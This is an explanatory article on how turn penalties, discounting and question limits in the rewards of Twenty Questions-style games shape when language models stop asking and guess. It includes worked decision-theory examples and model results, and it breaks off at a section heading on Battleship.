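# Question limits and turn penalties in the rewards of question-asking games

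## What a question costs in a guessing game

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of a thing and the other tries to work out what it is by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. Researchers use this game and others like it to train large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to ask for information they lack. The model plays many games, software scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring play more likely.

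The scoring rule in a guessing game can subtract points for every turn, shrink the prize as the game goes on, or count only whether the model won before reaching the limit. The *question price* is the reward a player gives up by asking one more question, whichever rule is used. It affects when a trained model stops asking and guesses.

### One game of Twenty Questions

In *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2023), two language models play each other. The *simulated answerer* knows the secret and may reply only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". The asker sees the conversation so far but not the secret. The *question limit* is 20 turns, and each turn is one question or guess together with its answer.

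In one of their games, OpenAI's GPT-4 had to identify a secret object, a guitar. Its first three questions established that the object was not alive, was man-made and would fit in one hand. The next four ruled out electronics, writing tools, metal objects and kitchenware. Turn 8 established that the object was for entertainment, and turn 11, after questions about sport and board games, that it had to do with music. Further questions established that it was a stringed instrument, and turn 14 ruled out the instruments common in a symphony orchestra. On turn 15 GPT-4 asked whether it was a guitar, and won.

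Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for its five best guesses before each turn, outside the game so that the request wouldn't affect play. Just before turn 11, the list was a deck of cards, a book, a paintbrush, a puzzle and dice. The eleventh question, about music, eliminated all five. It was among the most useful questions, even though the game was already running long by turn count.

Answerers also make mistakes, so an asker can reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion. Volunteers checked 300 of the simulated answerer's replies for each of the two sets of secrets and found about 3% of them wrong.

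### How a model learns from its games

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. An *episode* is one complete game. The *policy* is the model's way of choosing what to write next, given the conversation so far, and it is the thing that training changes. A *reward* is a number that the game software issues after a turn. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counting for less:

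G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number of at most 1 that multiplies a reward once for every turn of delay. If γ is 0.98, a 1-point win on turn 5 is worth 0.98⁴, or about 0.92 points, when seen from turn 1. If γ is 1, delay doesn't reduce the value of a win.

Many of the experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model plays several games with the same secret. The algorithm takes the total reward R of each game, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

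A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

The result, A, is the game's *advantage*. Training makes everything the model wrote in a game more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model plays four games, winning one on turn 5 and one on turn 20 and losing the other two on turn 20. If a win earns 1 and a loss 0, both wins get an advantage of +1, so training doesn't favor the quick one. Subtracting 0.02 per turn changes the advantage to +1.24 for the quick win and +0.73 for the slow one.

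Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters when the games earn similar rewards. With a penalty of 0.02 per turn, wins on turns 5 and 6 would score 0.90 and 0.88. In a group of those two games, the advantages are +1 and −1, so even a tiny penalty can supply the whole training signal once a model wins every time.

In this whole-game form, GRPO cannot use a discount factor because it treats the entire conversation as a single action. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, a library of training games, point out that this effectively fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly. However, this removes only the incentive that discounting would supply, and a designer can still include a penalty for questions in the total reward before the algorithm compares the games, as in the example above. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon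 Interaction*, modify the algorithm to compare attempts turn by turn, so that a good question in a lost game can still earn credit.

### Five pricing rules

The table compares five rules, each of which makes a win worth 1 before any reduction. W is 1 if the model wins and 0 if it loses, and T is the number of turns it took. The limit is 20 turns, the penalty c is 0.02 and the discount factor is 0.98.

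| Rule | Formula | Win at turn 5 | Win at turn 20 | Loss at turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only reward, with a limit | W | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Turn penalty | W − cT | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Success-gated penalty | W × (1 − cT) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Discount | W × γ^(T−1) | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Penalty beyond an allowance of 5 turns (wins only) | W × (1 − c × max(T − 5, 0)) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |

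When the reward depends only on success, a question uses up one of the twenty turns but deducts no points. The used turn matters only if the model later runs short of turns.

The turn penalty and the success-gated penalty score every win identically and differ only on losses. A plain turn penalty scores a long loss lower than a short one, while a success-gated penalty scores every loss zero, so a model that is going to lose isn't penalized for asking more questions.

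Under a discount, each extra turn lowers the reward by a fixed fraction of what remains. In the table, winning on turn 2 instead of turn 1 lowers the reward by 0.020, and winning on turn 20 instead of turn 19 lowers it by 0.014. Some success-gated rewards fall much faster. *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance* (2025) describes a game in which a model has up to 15 turns to find a number between 0 and 10,000, and a correct guess on turn t earns 100/t points. Winning on turn 2 instead of turn 1 lowers that reward by 50 points, and winning on turn 15 instead of turn 14 lowers it by less than half a point.

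Zhang and colleagues used the score in the last row of the table both to rank models and as a training reward. The first five turns carry no penalty, and each later turn subtracts 0.02 from the score for a win. The guitar game scored 0.80 under this rule. They call the design a heuristic, chosen because 0.02 gave a reasonable and stable reward, and acknowledge that better choices may exist.

Some training rewards for these games don't penalize questions. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, train models on Twenty Questions by rewarding *expected information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty from a question, usually measured in bits. With 16 equally likely secrets, a question that splits them eight and eight gains 1 bit, while asking about a single secret gains about 0.34 bits. This reward doesn't measure whether the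 answer was worth a turn.

### Where the turn penalty came from

Charging by the turn is older than language-model training. In the 2010s researchers used reinforcement learning to train spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone lines that helped callers find a restaurant or a hotel. *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* (2015) already describes a charge of 1 point per turn as common. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a live telephone service covering about 150 venues in Cambridge, England, on what had become the standard formula:

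R = 20W − T

A successful call of 5 turns earned 15 points, a successful call of 20 turns earned nothing, and a failed call of 20 turns lost 20 points. The turn penalty was meant to encourage short dialogues. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) explicitly state the assumption behind it, that a shorter dialogue is better.

Researchers used the figure of 20 in good part out of habit. In *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) took it as their baseline for consistency with earlier work, but criticized researchers for rarely considering the balance between success and length. They argued that if the reward for success is too large, a system learns to ignore how irritating it is to make callers repeat themselves, and if it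 is too small, the system offers unsuitable results before it has found out what the caller wants.

They then searched for a better success reward in each of six domains, using simulated callers and keeping the penalty at 1 point per turn. The rewards they chose ranged from 14 to 47. In a laptop-shopping task, raising the reward from 20 to 47 increased the success rate from 44.6% to 54.6% and lengthened the average dialogue from 7.5 to 8.7 turns. In one domain, Cambridge restaurants, the chosen reward of 14 slightly lowered the success rate. The results are still evidence against using the same ratio of success reward to turn penalty for every task.

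The default reward stayed in use anyway. It came with PyDial, a public toolkit for building dialogue systems, as *Cross-domain Dialogue Policy Transfer via Simultaneous Speech-act and Slot Alignment* (2018) mentions when explaining its own reward. In *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, Rojas-Barahona (2021) still called it the most commonly adopted reward for task-oriented dialogues.

Guessing games for language models use the same form with very different figures. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a set of training tasks, subtracts 1 point for every question that fails to name the secret and nothing for the one that does. A win on turn 5 scores −4, a win on turn 20 scores −19 and a loss scores −20. Winning on turn 20 is therefore worth only one turn's penalty more than losing, whereas a win in the telephone formula was worth 20 turns. Auzina and colleagues give 2.00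 for a win and subtract 0.05 per turn, a ratio of 40 to 1. Turn penalties in two studies can therefore differ by a factor of 40 relative to the value of a win.

### Final guesses and repeatable guesses

Games also differ in what happens after a wrong guess. A *final guess* ends the game whether it is right or wrong. In GuessWhat?!, the game in *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (2017), the asker looks at a picture, asks yes-or-no questions about a hidden object in it, and then makes a final guess by picking one object from a list. A *repeatable guess* uses up one turn if it is wrong, and play goes on. In another game from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 guessed a keyboard and a mouse before correctly guessing a printer.

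Guessing too early means something different in the two cases, as turn 14 of the guitar game illustrates. GPT-4's five best guesses at that point were ukulele, violin, guitar, mandolin and harp. Suppose these were the only possibilities, all equally likely, and that the question about orchestras separates the violin and harp from the other three.

If the first guess ends the game, guessing one of the five instruments at once wins one time in five, and asking a question first raises that to two in five. With a penalty of 0.02 of a win per turn, asking gives a net gain of 0.18 of a win. If the model can keep guessing and has enough turns, it will find the answer whether or not it asks. Naming the instruments one after another takes 3 turns on average, and asking about orchestras first reduces that to 2.8. In this game, asking gains only 0.004 of a win, so guessing early makes little difference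 to the reward.

Repeatedly guessing early can still use up many of the game's twenty turns, even though each guess takes only one. Zhang and colleagues list "early enumeration" among the failings of weaker models, in which a model goes through possibilities one at a time before asking the broad questions that would narrow them down.

A question can also work as a guess. In one game from Auzina and colleagues, the secret was "honeycrisp", and the model won by asking whether the word was an apple known for being sweet, "like a Fuji apple or a Honeycrisp apple". Zhang and colleagues likewise count a win whenever the secret appears anywhere in what the asker writes. Abdulhai and colleagues are stricter, and check that the secret is the only noun in the question and comes at the end. Under the looser checks, a model can make several guesses in one turn by attaching examples to its question.

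### Asking too much and guessing too soon

Whether a question was worth asking depends on its price. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, put the comparison in a form that goes back to the decision theory of the 1960s. Let V(now) be the expected reward of making the best available guess at once, and V(after) the expected reward of guessing once the answer is in, averaged over the possible answers. The value of the question is the difference, and the player should ask only if

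V(after) − V(now) > c

Suppose a model is 90% sure of the secret and can ask one question that would settle it. If a correct final guess earns 1, guessing now has an expected reward of 0.9 and guessing after the answer earns 1, so the question is worth 0.1. The model should ask if the penalty for a question is 0.02 and guess if it is 0.20. If a correct guess earns 10, as in the medical-diagnosis game that Dong and colleagues set beside an animal-guessing game worth 1, the same question is worth 1, and the model should ask even when the penalty is 0.20. The question removes about 0.47 bits of uncertainty in every case, so information gain alone can't determine whether the model should ask.

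The benefit of a question has to include what the player can gain by building on its answer with later questions, so looking one question ahead is not always enough. With 1,000 equally likely secrets, a perfect halving question raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.1% to 0.2%, a gain of 0.001 that is far below a penalty of 0.02. A player who applied the test literally would guess at once and almost certainly lose, even though ten such questions would all but guarantee a win for a total penalty of 0.20.

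With that proviso, *over-asking* is asking a question whose expected benefit is smaller than its penalty. A *premature guess* is one made when one or more further questions would have been worth the penalty. Both definitions depend on what the asker could know at the time. GPT-4 would have won a turn sooner by guessing "guitar" on turn 14, but on the assumptions above, asking about orchestras was still narrowly the better move.

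So a long game doesn't necessarily contain a mistake. Even a useless question, such as a repeat of an earlier one, counts as over-asking only if it lowers the reward. Any turn penalty makes it do so, but if the reward depends only on success and there are turns to spare, the question doesn't affect the reward, though it might still bother a person who has to answer it twice.

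## What each reward rule tells an ideal player to do

An ideal player knows how likely each secret is and what every answer would rule out, and can work through any sequence of questions before asking the first one. Language models aren't ideal players, and the worked examples below are calculations, not findings about models. The examples show which behavior earns the most under each reward rule, so they can be used to tell when a player is asking too much or guessing too soon.

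### Paying for each observation

Statisticians studied this problem in the 1940s. In one example from *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), an inspector must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods without knowing how many units are defective. Testing every unit would cost too much, so the inspector tests some and then decides.

Wald proved that when each observation costs the same amount c, the best procedure compares two numbers at every step. One is the expected loss from deciding now. The other is c plus the expected loss from making one more observation and then continuing in the best possible way. In terms of rewards, with b standing for the player's current beliefs about the secret, the rule is

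V(b) = max { G(b), −c + average of V(b′) }

G(b) is the expected reward of guessing immediately, and b′ is what the player will believe after the next answer. V appears on both sides of the equation because the value of a question includes the value of every later question that builds on it.

In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) characterized the best procedure under very general assumptions about the observations and their costs. They and Wald also covered the case with a maximum number of observations, which corresponds to a question limit. The player works backward from the point where no questions are left and the only option is to guess. With one question left, the player compares guessing now with asking and then guessing, and so on up to the full limit.

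Wald also showed that a limit of m observations raises the expected loss by at most 1/(cm), if each observation carries a penalty of c points and a wrong decision loses at most 1 point. With a penalty of 0.2 and a limit of 20, the increase is at most 0.25 points. The limit matters less as the penalty rises, because the player is less likely to want many observations. The proof assumes repeated observations of the same kind, like units from a production line, so the bound doesn't carry over exactly to Twenty Questions, where the player chooses a different question each time.

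### How many questions a game needs

The number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a secret depends on its *entropy*, H, which measures the player's initial uncertainty in bits. With n equally likely secrets, H is log₂ n, so eight secrets give 3 bits. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2017) states the classical result that any strategy that always identifies the secret needs at least H questions on average, and that the best strategy needs fewer than H + 1.

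Huffman coding, a method for compressing data, produces the best strategy. It repeatedly joins the two least likely secrets or groups of secrets until only one group is left, and each join becomes a question. If four secrets have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the player asks about the most likely secret first, then the next most likely, and then asks a question that separates the last two. This takes 1.75 questions on average, which equals the entropy.

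These bounds apply to the number of questions needed to work out the secret, but a real game usually ends when the player names the secret and the answerer says yes. Gill and Wu (2010) proved in *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* that the average number of questions still lies between H and H + 1 when the player has to end on a yes. In the example with four secrets, a player who has eliminated the first three must still use a turn to name the fourth, which raises the average from 1.75 to 1.875.

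The same requirement halves the number of secrets a player can be sure of finding. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ secrets, or about a million. If the player has to use the twentieth turn to name the secret, only nineteen are left for narrowing it down, which is enough for 2¹⁹ secrets, or 524,288.

The total penalty for identifying the secret with certainty is the number of questions needed times the penalty per question. For 1,000 equally likely secrets the entropy is 9.97 bits, so an ideal player needs about 10 questions. The player loses about 0.2 points if the penalty is 0.02 per question, and about 1 point, as much as a win is worth, if it is 0.10.

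### One final guess among eight secrets

Suppose there are eight equally likely secrets and each question cuts the remaining ones in half. The player then makes one final guess, which earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each question costs c and the guess itself is free. After k questions the guess is right with probability 2^k/8, so the expected reward is

2^k/8 − kc

| Questions asked | Chance of winning | Reward at c = 0.1 | Reward at c = 0.2 | Reward at c = 0.3 |
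|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Asking all three questions earns 1 − 3c, which beats an immediate guess if c is below 7/24 (about 0.29). Above that, the player should guess at once. Asking one or two questions is never the best plan for any value of c. A designer who raised the penalty from 0.28 to 0.30, hoping to save one question, would lead an ideal player to ask none.

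The threshold also depends on the penalty for a wrong guess. If a wrong guess loses 1 point instead of scoring 0, guessing at once has an expected reward of −0.75, and asking three questions is the best plan as long as the penalty per question is at most 0.58. If a wrong guess loses L points, the threshold is 0.29 × (1 + L). In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) study a version in which the game continues until only one possibility is left. They compare this to an infinite penalty for wrong guesses, and argue that it suits medical diagnosis, where a doctor wants to rule out the alternatives before starting treatment. With an infinite penalty for wrong guesses, no finite penalty per question would justify guessing early.

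Letting the player abstain instead of guessing lowers the threshold again. *Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this rule, the player in the eight-secret game should ask all three questions if c is below 0.33 and abstain otherwise.

Under a discount γ, each halving question doubles the chance of winning and multiplies the value of a win by γ, so the expected reward after k questions is (2γ)^k/8. Asking is worthwhile whenever γ exceeds 0.5, and designers usually choose values far closer to 1. The threshold is higher when the player is already fairly sure. At 90% certainty, a question that would reveal the answer is worth asking only if γ is above 0.9.

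A success-gated penalty leads to a more gradual change. The expected reward is (2^k/8) × (1 − kc). With a penalty of c = 0.3 per question, asking two questions earns 0.20, asking three earns 0.10 and guessing at once earns 0.125. Two questions are best because the penalty applies only half the time, whereas a third question would make both the win and the penalty certain.

| Rule in the eight-secret game | Best number of questions |
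|---|---|
| Success-only reward, with at least 3 questions allowed | 3 or more |
| Turn penalty | 3 if c is below 0.29, otherwise 0 |
| Turn penalty, and a wrong guess loses 1 | 3 if c is below 0.58, otherwise 0 |
| Success-gated penalty | 3 if c is below 0.25, 2 up to 0.33, 1 up to 0.50, then 0 |
| Discount | 3 if γ is above 0.5, otherwise 0 |

So the same numerical penalty can call for different behavior depending on how the reward treats losses.

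### Why looking one question ahead isn't enough

With a penalty of 0.2 per question, the best plan in the eight-secret game asks three questions and earns 0.40. A player who looks only one question ahead guesses at once, because guessing now earns 0.125 on average, while asking one question and then guessing earns 0.05. A player who looks two questions ahead also guesses at once, because asking two questions and then guessing earns only 0.10.

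Looking only one question ahead fails because questions become more valuable as the game goes on. The first raises the chance of a correct guess by 1/8, the second by 1/4 and the third by 1/2. If someone forced this player to ask the first question, the player would then compare 0.25 for guessing with 0.30 for asking, and would keep asking until the end.

According to the lecture chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, one-step lookahead is optimal in a game with a fixed maximum length if, whenever stopping is the right choice under that rule, it would remain so at every later stage, whatever the player learned by continuing. The eight-secret game with a turn penalty of 0.2 does not meet this condition.

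The chapter also shows that one-step lookahead, given accurate probabilities, can err only by stopping too early. If it favors continuing, at least one plan beats stopping, so continuing is right. If it favors stopping, a longer plan may still be better, and the player may guess too soon. The same applies to the one-question comparison from Dong and colleagues in the previous section.

A rule that looks only one step ahead has the most trouble with questions that prepare for later ones. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which concerns when to abandon a partly finished experiment, gives a small example. The first observation always reads 0, and the second reads 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each observation carries a penalty of 1/8. The first can't improve the result, so a one-step rule stops, even though making both has an expected net gain of 1/4. Broad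 questions in Twenty Questions can work similarly. Learning that the secret is a musical instrument may barely improve an immediate guess, but it makes the next several questions much more useful.

Sengupta proves that the problem can occur however many questions ahead the player looks. Suppose the player must say whether the number of ones among three hidden random bits is odd or even, and loses some reward for each bit it asks to see. Seeing one or two bits reveals nothing about the answer, so a player who looks only one or two questions ahead sees no reason to start, even though seeing all three would settle it. The result also holds when the answers contain some noise.

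People use short lookahead anyway because full lookahead takes so much computation. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, explain that designers of expert systems, programs that advise on problems such as medical diagnosis, avoided the exact calculation by assuming that only one more test would follow. Sengupta estimates that the work grows roughly as the product of the number of questions and the number of possible answers, raised to the power of the depth. With 32 yes-or-no questions, looking three ahead takes about 64³, or 262,000, steps, and looking twenty ahead would take more than 10³⁶.

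Another weakness of one-step lookahead is that it doesn't distinguish good questions from bad ones in games with a final guess. With eight equally likely secrets, any yes-or-no question that rules something out raises the chance of a correct immediate guess from 1/8 to 2/8, whether it splits the secrets four and four or asks about a single one. Expected information gain does distinguish these two questions, giving 1 bit for the even split and 0.54 bits for the single secret.

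Information gain is therefore useful for choosing a question. Sengupta tested planning programs that combine it with an exact calculation of whether continuing is worth the penalty. On simulated tasks with noisy answers, the best of these scored within about 0.003 of exact three-question lookahead while doing about a twelfth of the search. A program that chose questions by information gain alone and always used every question it was allowed had an average score below zero.

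The combined method is also limited, because it measures information about a hidden cause and the designer has to decide what counts as part of that cause. When Sengupta included the answer to an irrelevant question in the description of the cause, the same program's score fell by 0.036, because it could now gain information that had no bearing on the decision.

### When a wrong guess costs only a turn

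In a game with repeatable guesses, naming a candidate is also a kind of question. Under the LMRL Gym rule, the player loses 1 point every turn except the one that names the secret. When two equally likely secrets remain, a player who names one wins immediately half the time and otherwise loses 1 point, for an expected score of −0.5. A player who first asks a question that separates them always loses 1 point before naming the right one, for a score of −1.

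With three secrets left, naming one fails two times in three. A failure loses the player 1 point and leaves two secrets, where the expected score is −0.5. The expected score with three secrets is therefore ⅔ × (−1 − 0.5), or −1. The table continues the calculation, assuming that the player can split the remaining secrets as evenly as possible and plays perfectly afterward.

| Secrets left | Name one now | Ask a splitting question | Best expected score |
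|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.33 | −1.0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| 8 | −2.88 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Under this rule, naming candidates is the best strategy when two or three remain, ties with halving the set when four remain, and is worse when five or more remain. A model that starts naming candidates when three remain is playing correctly, while one that starts at eight loses about 0.4 points.

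The tie at four holds only if the secrets are equally likely. Gill and Wu show that if they are not, naming them from most to least likely takes fewer turns on average than halving first. The difference equals the probability of the most likely secret minus that of the least likely. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, naming takes 2.0 turns on average and halving first takes 2.3. Gill and Wu suggest the comparison as a bar bet, since most people would expect halving to win when the probabilities are close.

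With more secrets, an early guess can still be worthwhile if one secret is likely enough. For secrets with a natural order, such as numbers or dates, Dagan and colleagues give a strategy that never averages more than H + 1 questions. The player asks about the likeliest secret directly if its probability is above 0.3, and otherwise asks the "is it less than…?" question that comes closest to an even split. They don't require the player to end by naming the secret, but their cutoff is consistent with the table, where naming wins at a probability of 1/3 and ties at 1/4.

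Under this rule, a win on turn 20 is worth only 1 point more than a loss, so speed can matter more than winning. A risky plan that wins half its games on turn 5 and loses the rest on turn 20 averages −12, while a safe plan that always wins on turn 14 earns −13. An ideal player would therefore choose the risky plan. Under the telephone formula, 20W − T, the risky plan averages −2.5 and the safe one earns 6, so an ideal player would choose the safe plan.

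### When only winning counts

If questions don't reduce the reward, the player should ask anything that might help. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* state as a basic theorem that getting free evidence before deciding is strictly better when the evidence might change the decision. A player with a success-only reward and a final guess should therefore never guess while in doubt if the limit still allows a useful question.

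The theorem gives the player no reason to stop asking, though. Once the player knows the secret, another question can't change the guess, but it doesn't reduce the reward either if there are turns to spare. Winning after 5 questions and winning after 20 both earn 1 point, so the player is indifferent between them.

A limit gives the player a reason not to waste questions, but only when they are scarce. In the eight-secret game with a limit of three questions, wasting one cuts the chance of winning from 1 to 0.5. With a limit of twenty, the player can waste seventeen questions without lowering that chance, but wasting an eighteenth cuts it to 0.5.

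This indifference carries over to training with GRPO. Suppose a model wins four games, on turns 5, 8, 12 and 20. With a success-only reward, all four score 1, which is also the group's average. The standard deviation is 0, but software usually adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0 and the reward provides no learning signal. A group of four losses has the same problem. While a model still loses some games by running out of turns, training can indirectly favor shorter play, but this effect disappears once it always wins.

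When every game in a group is a win, any turn penalty restores a signal in GRPO that favors shorter games, but the size of the penalty doesn't change that signal. The advantages of the four wins become +1.11, +0.58, −0.13 and −1.55 whether the penalty is 0.001 or 0.1. An ideal player, however, could ask ten questions under the smaller penalty and none under the larger one.

The same cancellation can encourage hasty wrong guesses when a model loses every game in a group. If guesses are final and the reward includes a plain turn penalty, the quickest loss gets the highest advantage, so training makes it more likely even if a few more questions would have found the secret. A success-gated penalty avoids this by scoring all the losses 0.

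### Noisy answers and uneven questions

The examples so far assume that every answer is correct. If each answer in the eight-secret game has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, three questions lead to the right secret 91% of the time instead of always. The penalty per question at which the player should stop asking then falls from 0.29 to 0.26. Zhang and colleagues' games had about this error rate. With 10% errors, the penalty falls to 0.20.

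Errors can also make it worthwhile to repeat a question. Asking one of the three questions a second time does not help by itself, because if the answers disagree, the player can only toss a coin between them, and the overall chance of being right on that point stays at 97%. Asking a third time to break a tie raises the chance to 99.7%. The extra checking takes 1.06 questions on average and is worthwhile if the penalty per question is below about 0.024, so it is barely worthwhile at 0.02. This works only if the errors are independent, since a program that makes the same mistake every time would give the same wrong answer again.

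*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) describes a similar case, in which a player must choose between an item of known value and one of uncertain value. The player can first take noisy measurements of the uncertain item, with a penalty for each. One measurement isn't worth its penalty, so a player who looks only one step ahead takes the known item immediately, even though several measurements in a row would have been worth their combined penalty.

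Uneven questions have a larger effect than occasional errors. In *Human-Assisted Graph Search*, Parameswaran, Das Sarma and colleagues (2011) study how to classify images by paying people to answer yes-or-no questions. They note that very general questions, such as whether a picture shows a vehicle, usually get a yes, and very specific ones, such as whether it shows a particular model of car, usually get a no, so the answers to both kinds reveal little.

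Suppose every question about 1,000 equally likely secrets splits the probability 90 to 10. Each answer then provides 0.47 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for an even split, so identifying the secret takes at least 21 questions on average, more than the usual limit of twenty. At a penalty of 0.05 per question, a player who can halve the secrets each time loses about 0.50 in penalties. A player limited to 90–10 questions would lose more in penalties than the win is worth, and would do better to guess at once than to keep asking until certain.

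Cui and colleagues show that if the player can ask any question and the number of secrets is a power of two, splitting the remaining secrets evenly each time minimizes the worst-case number of questions. If the player must choose from a fixed list, finding good questions is much harder. Even for a known secret, deciding whether some set of k questions would single it out is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

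When to stop therefore depends on how good the player's later questions will be. In the eight-secret game, a player who can only ask about one secret at a time needs 4.4 questions on average to be certain, and should guess immediately if the penalty per question is above 0.20. A player who can halve the remaining secrets with each question should still ask all three questions at a penalty of 0.25. A model that asks poor questions may be right to guess earlier than an ideal player would.

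## When models stop asking without game training

A model that asks too many questions after training may have learned to do so from its reward, or it may have played that way from the start. The reward is the cause only if the same model behaved differently in the same game before training. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 show how models play as released. Their developers had already trained them with other rewards, which may have affected how readily they ask questions.

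### Animals and diseases

Dong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash play two versions of Twenty Questions. In one, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess earned 1 point. In the other, it started from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient and had to pick one of 15 diseases, and a correct guess earned 10 points. The researchers scored the games twice, once with a penalty of 0.01 per question and once with 0.05.

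They compared several ways of deciding when to stop. The model could decide for itself, ask a fixed number of questions, continue until its self-rated confidence reached a threshold such as 90%, or follow the value-of-information rule. Each cell in the table gives the average number of questions and the share of correct guesses.

| When the model guesses | GPT-4.1, animals | GPT-4.1, diseases | Gemini, animals | Gemini, diseases |
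|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it decides to | 17.8, 68% | 6.3, 53% | 4.8, 28% | 6.4, 37% |
| After 5 questions | 5, 24% | 5, 51% | 5, 16% | 5, 29% |
| After 10 questions | 10, 60% | 10, 78% | 10, 33% | 10, 30% |
| After 20 questions (animals only) | 20, 87% | – | 20, 39% | – |
| At 90% confidence | 8.5, 59% | 6.5, 65% | 11.3, 36% | 9.3, 30% |
| Value of information, penalty 0.01 | 11.8, 76% | 8.1, 78% | 8.5, 28% | 7.6, 55% |
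| Value of information, penalty 0.05 | 11.5, 74% | 8.0, 78% | 4.2, 15% | 7.0, 50% |

When GPT-4.1 could choose when to stop, it asked nearly three times as many questions about an animal worth 1 point as about a disease worth 10. Some of that difference makes sense, because 100 animals take more questions to tell apart than 15 diseases, and the disease game began with information about the patient. But GPT-4.1 stopped too early on the diseases. Asking ten questions every time raised its success rate from 53% to 78%, which added an average of 2.5 points per game and increased penalties by less than 0.2 points.

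The penalty determines whether the model asked too many questions about the animals. At 0.05 per question, it lost 0.89 points for its 17.8 questions, while its correct guesses earned only 0.68 points on average, so it would have done better to guess at random immediately. At 0.01, the deduction for the same questions is 0.18 points, and the model would have scored even higher by asking all twenty. It could not adjust to the penalty because its instructions did not include the penalty or the points.

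Gemini asked about five questions in the animal game under the same instructions. Longer games didn't help it much. Going from 10 questions to 20 raised its success rate from 33% to 39%, and going from 5 to 10 on the diseases raised it from 29% to 30%. Its main problem was choosing useful questions or drawing conclusions from the answers.

### The value-of-information rule

The rule that Dong and colleagues tested uses the language model to estimate every quantity it needs. Before each turn, the program takes these steps:

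1. The model proposes a few yes-or-no questions (five in these games) and estimates how likely each remaining secret is.
2. For each proposed question, the model predicts the answer for every possible secret, which gives the probability of each answer.
3. The model re-estimates the probabilities of the secrets after each possible answer, and the program averages the expected reward of the best guess over the answers.

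The model asks the best question if that average beats guessing now by more than the penalty. Otherwise it guesses.

Suppose three secrets have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the answer to a question is yes only for the second. A guess made now is right half the time. The answer is yes with probability 0.3, and the guess is then certain to be right. After a no, the guess is right 71% of the time, so the average is 80%. The question is therefore worth 0.3 points in the animal game and 3 points in the disease game, before the penalty.

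In one example game with a penalty of 0.05, the model had to identify an animal, and the rule stopped after 8 questions, when the model was 55% confident. A 90% confidence threshold would have continued to question 17. In another game with the same penalty, the model had to diagnose a disease. The threshold stopped at question 9 with a confident but wrong diagnosis, while the rule continued to question 13 and got it right.

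The rule considers only the next question, so with 100 equally likely animals and a penalty of 0.05, a player using exact probabilities would guess immediately. GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 questions on average. In the example game, the estimated value of a question near the start was 0.26 points, but with accurate probabilities it would have been a few hundredths at most. The model's overestimates probably compensated for the short lookahead, and may also explain why raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 barely changed how many questions it asked.

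Dong and colleagues report scores for ten animal games plus one disease case. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.05, the rule scored 9.07, compared with 8.30 for always asking ten questions and 2.89 when the model decided for itself. With a penalty of 0.01, always asking the maximum scored slightly higher than the rule, 14.40 against 14.14.

Gemini's results were weaker. At a penalty of 0.05, the rule scored 4.05, only 0.26 more than Gemini's own stopping decisions, and all of that gain came from the diseases. In the animal game, the rule lost 0.06 points per game on average, so an immediate guess would have been better. In a separate test of higher penalties, the rule scored below the best alternative at both 0.10 and 0.20. At 0.20 it averaged −0.96, while never asking scored 0.

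The researchers chose these penalties without measuring how much a question bothers a user, and they assumed that the tenth question bothers a user as much as the first. The experiment therefore tests how well a program responds to a given penalty, but it doesn't show whether 0.01 or 0.05 is realistic.

### Questions and shots in Battleship

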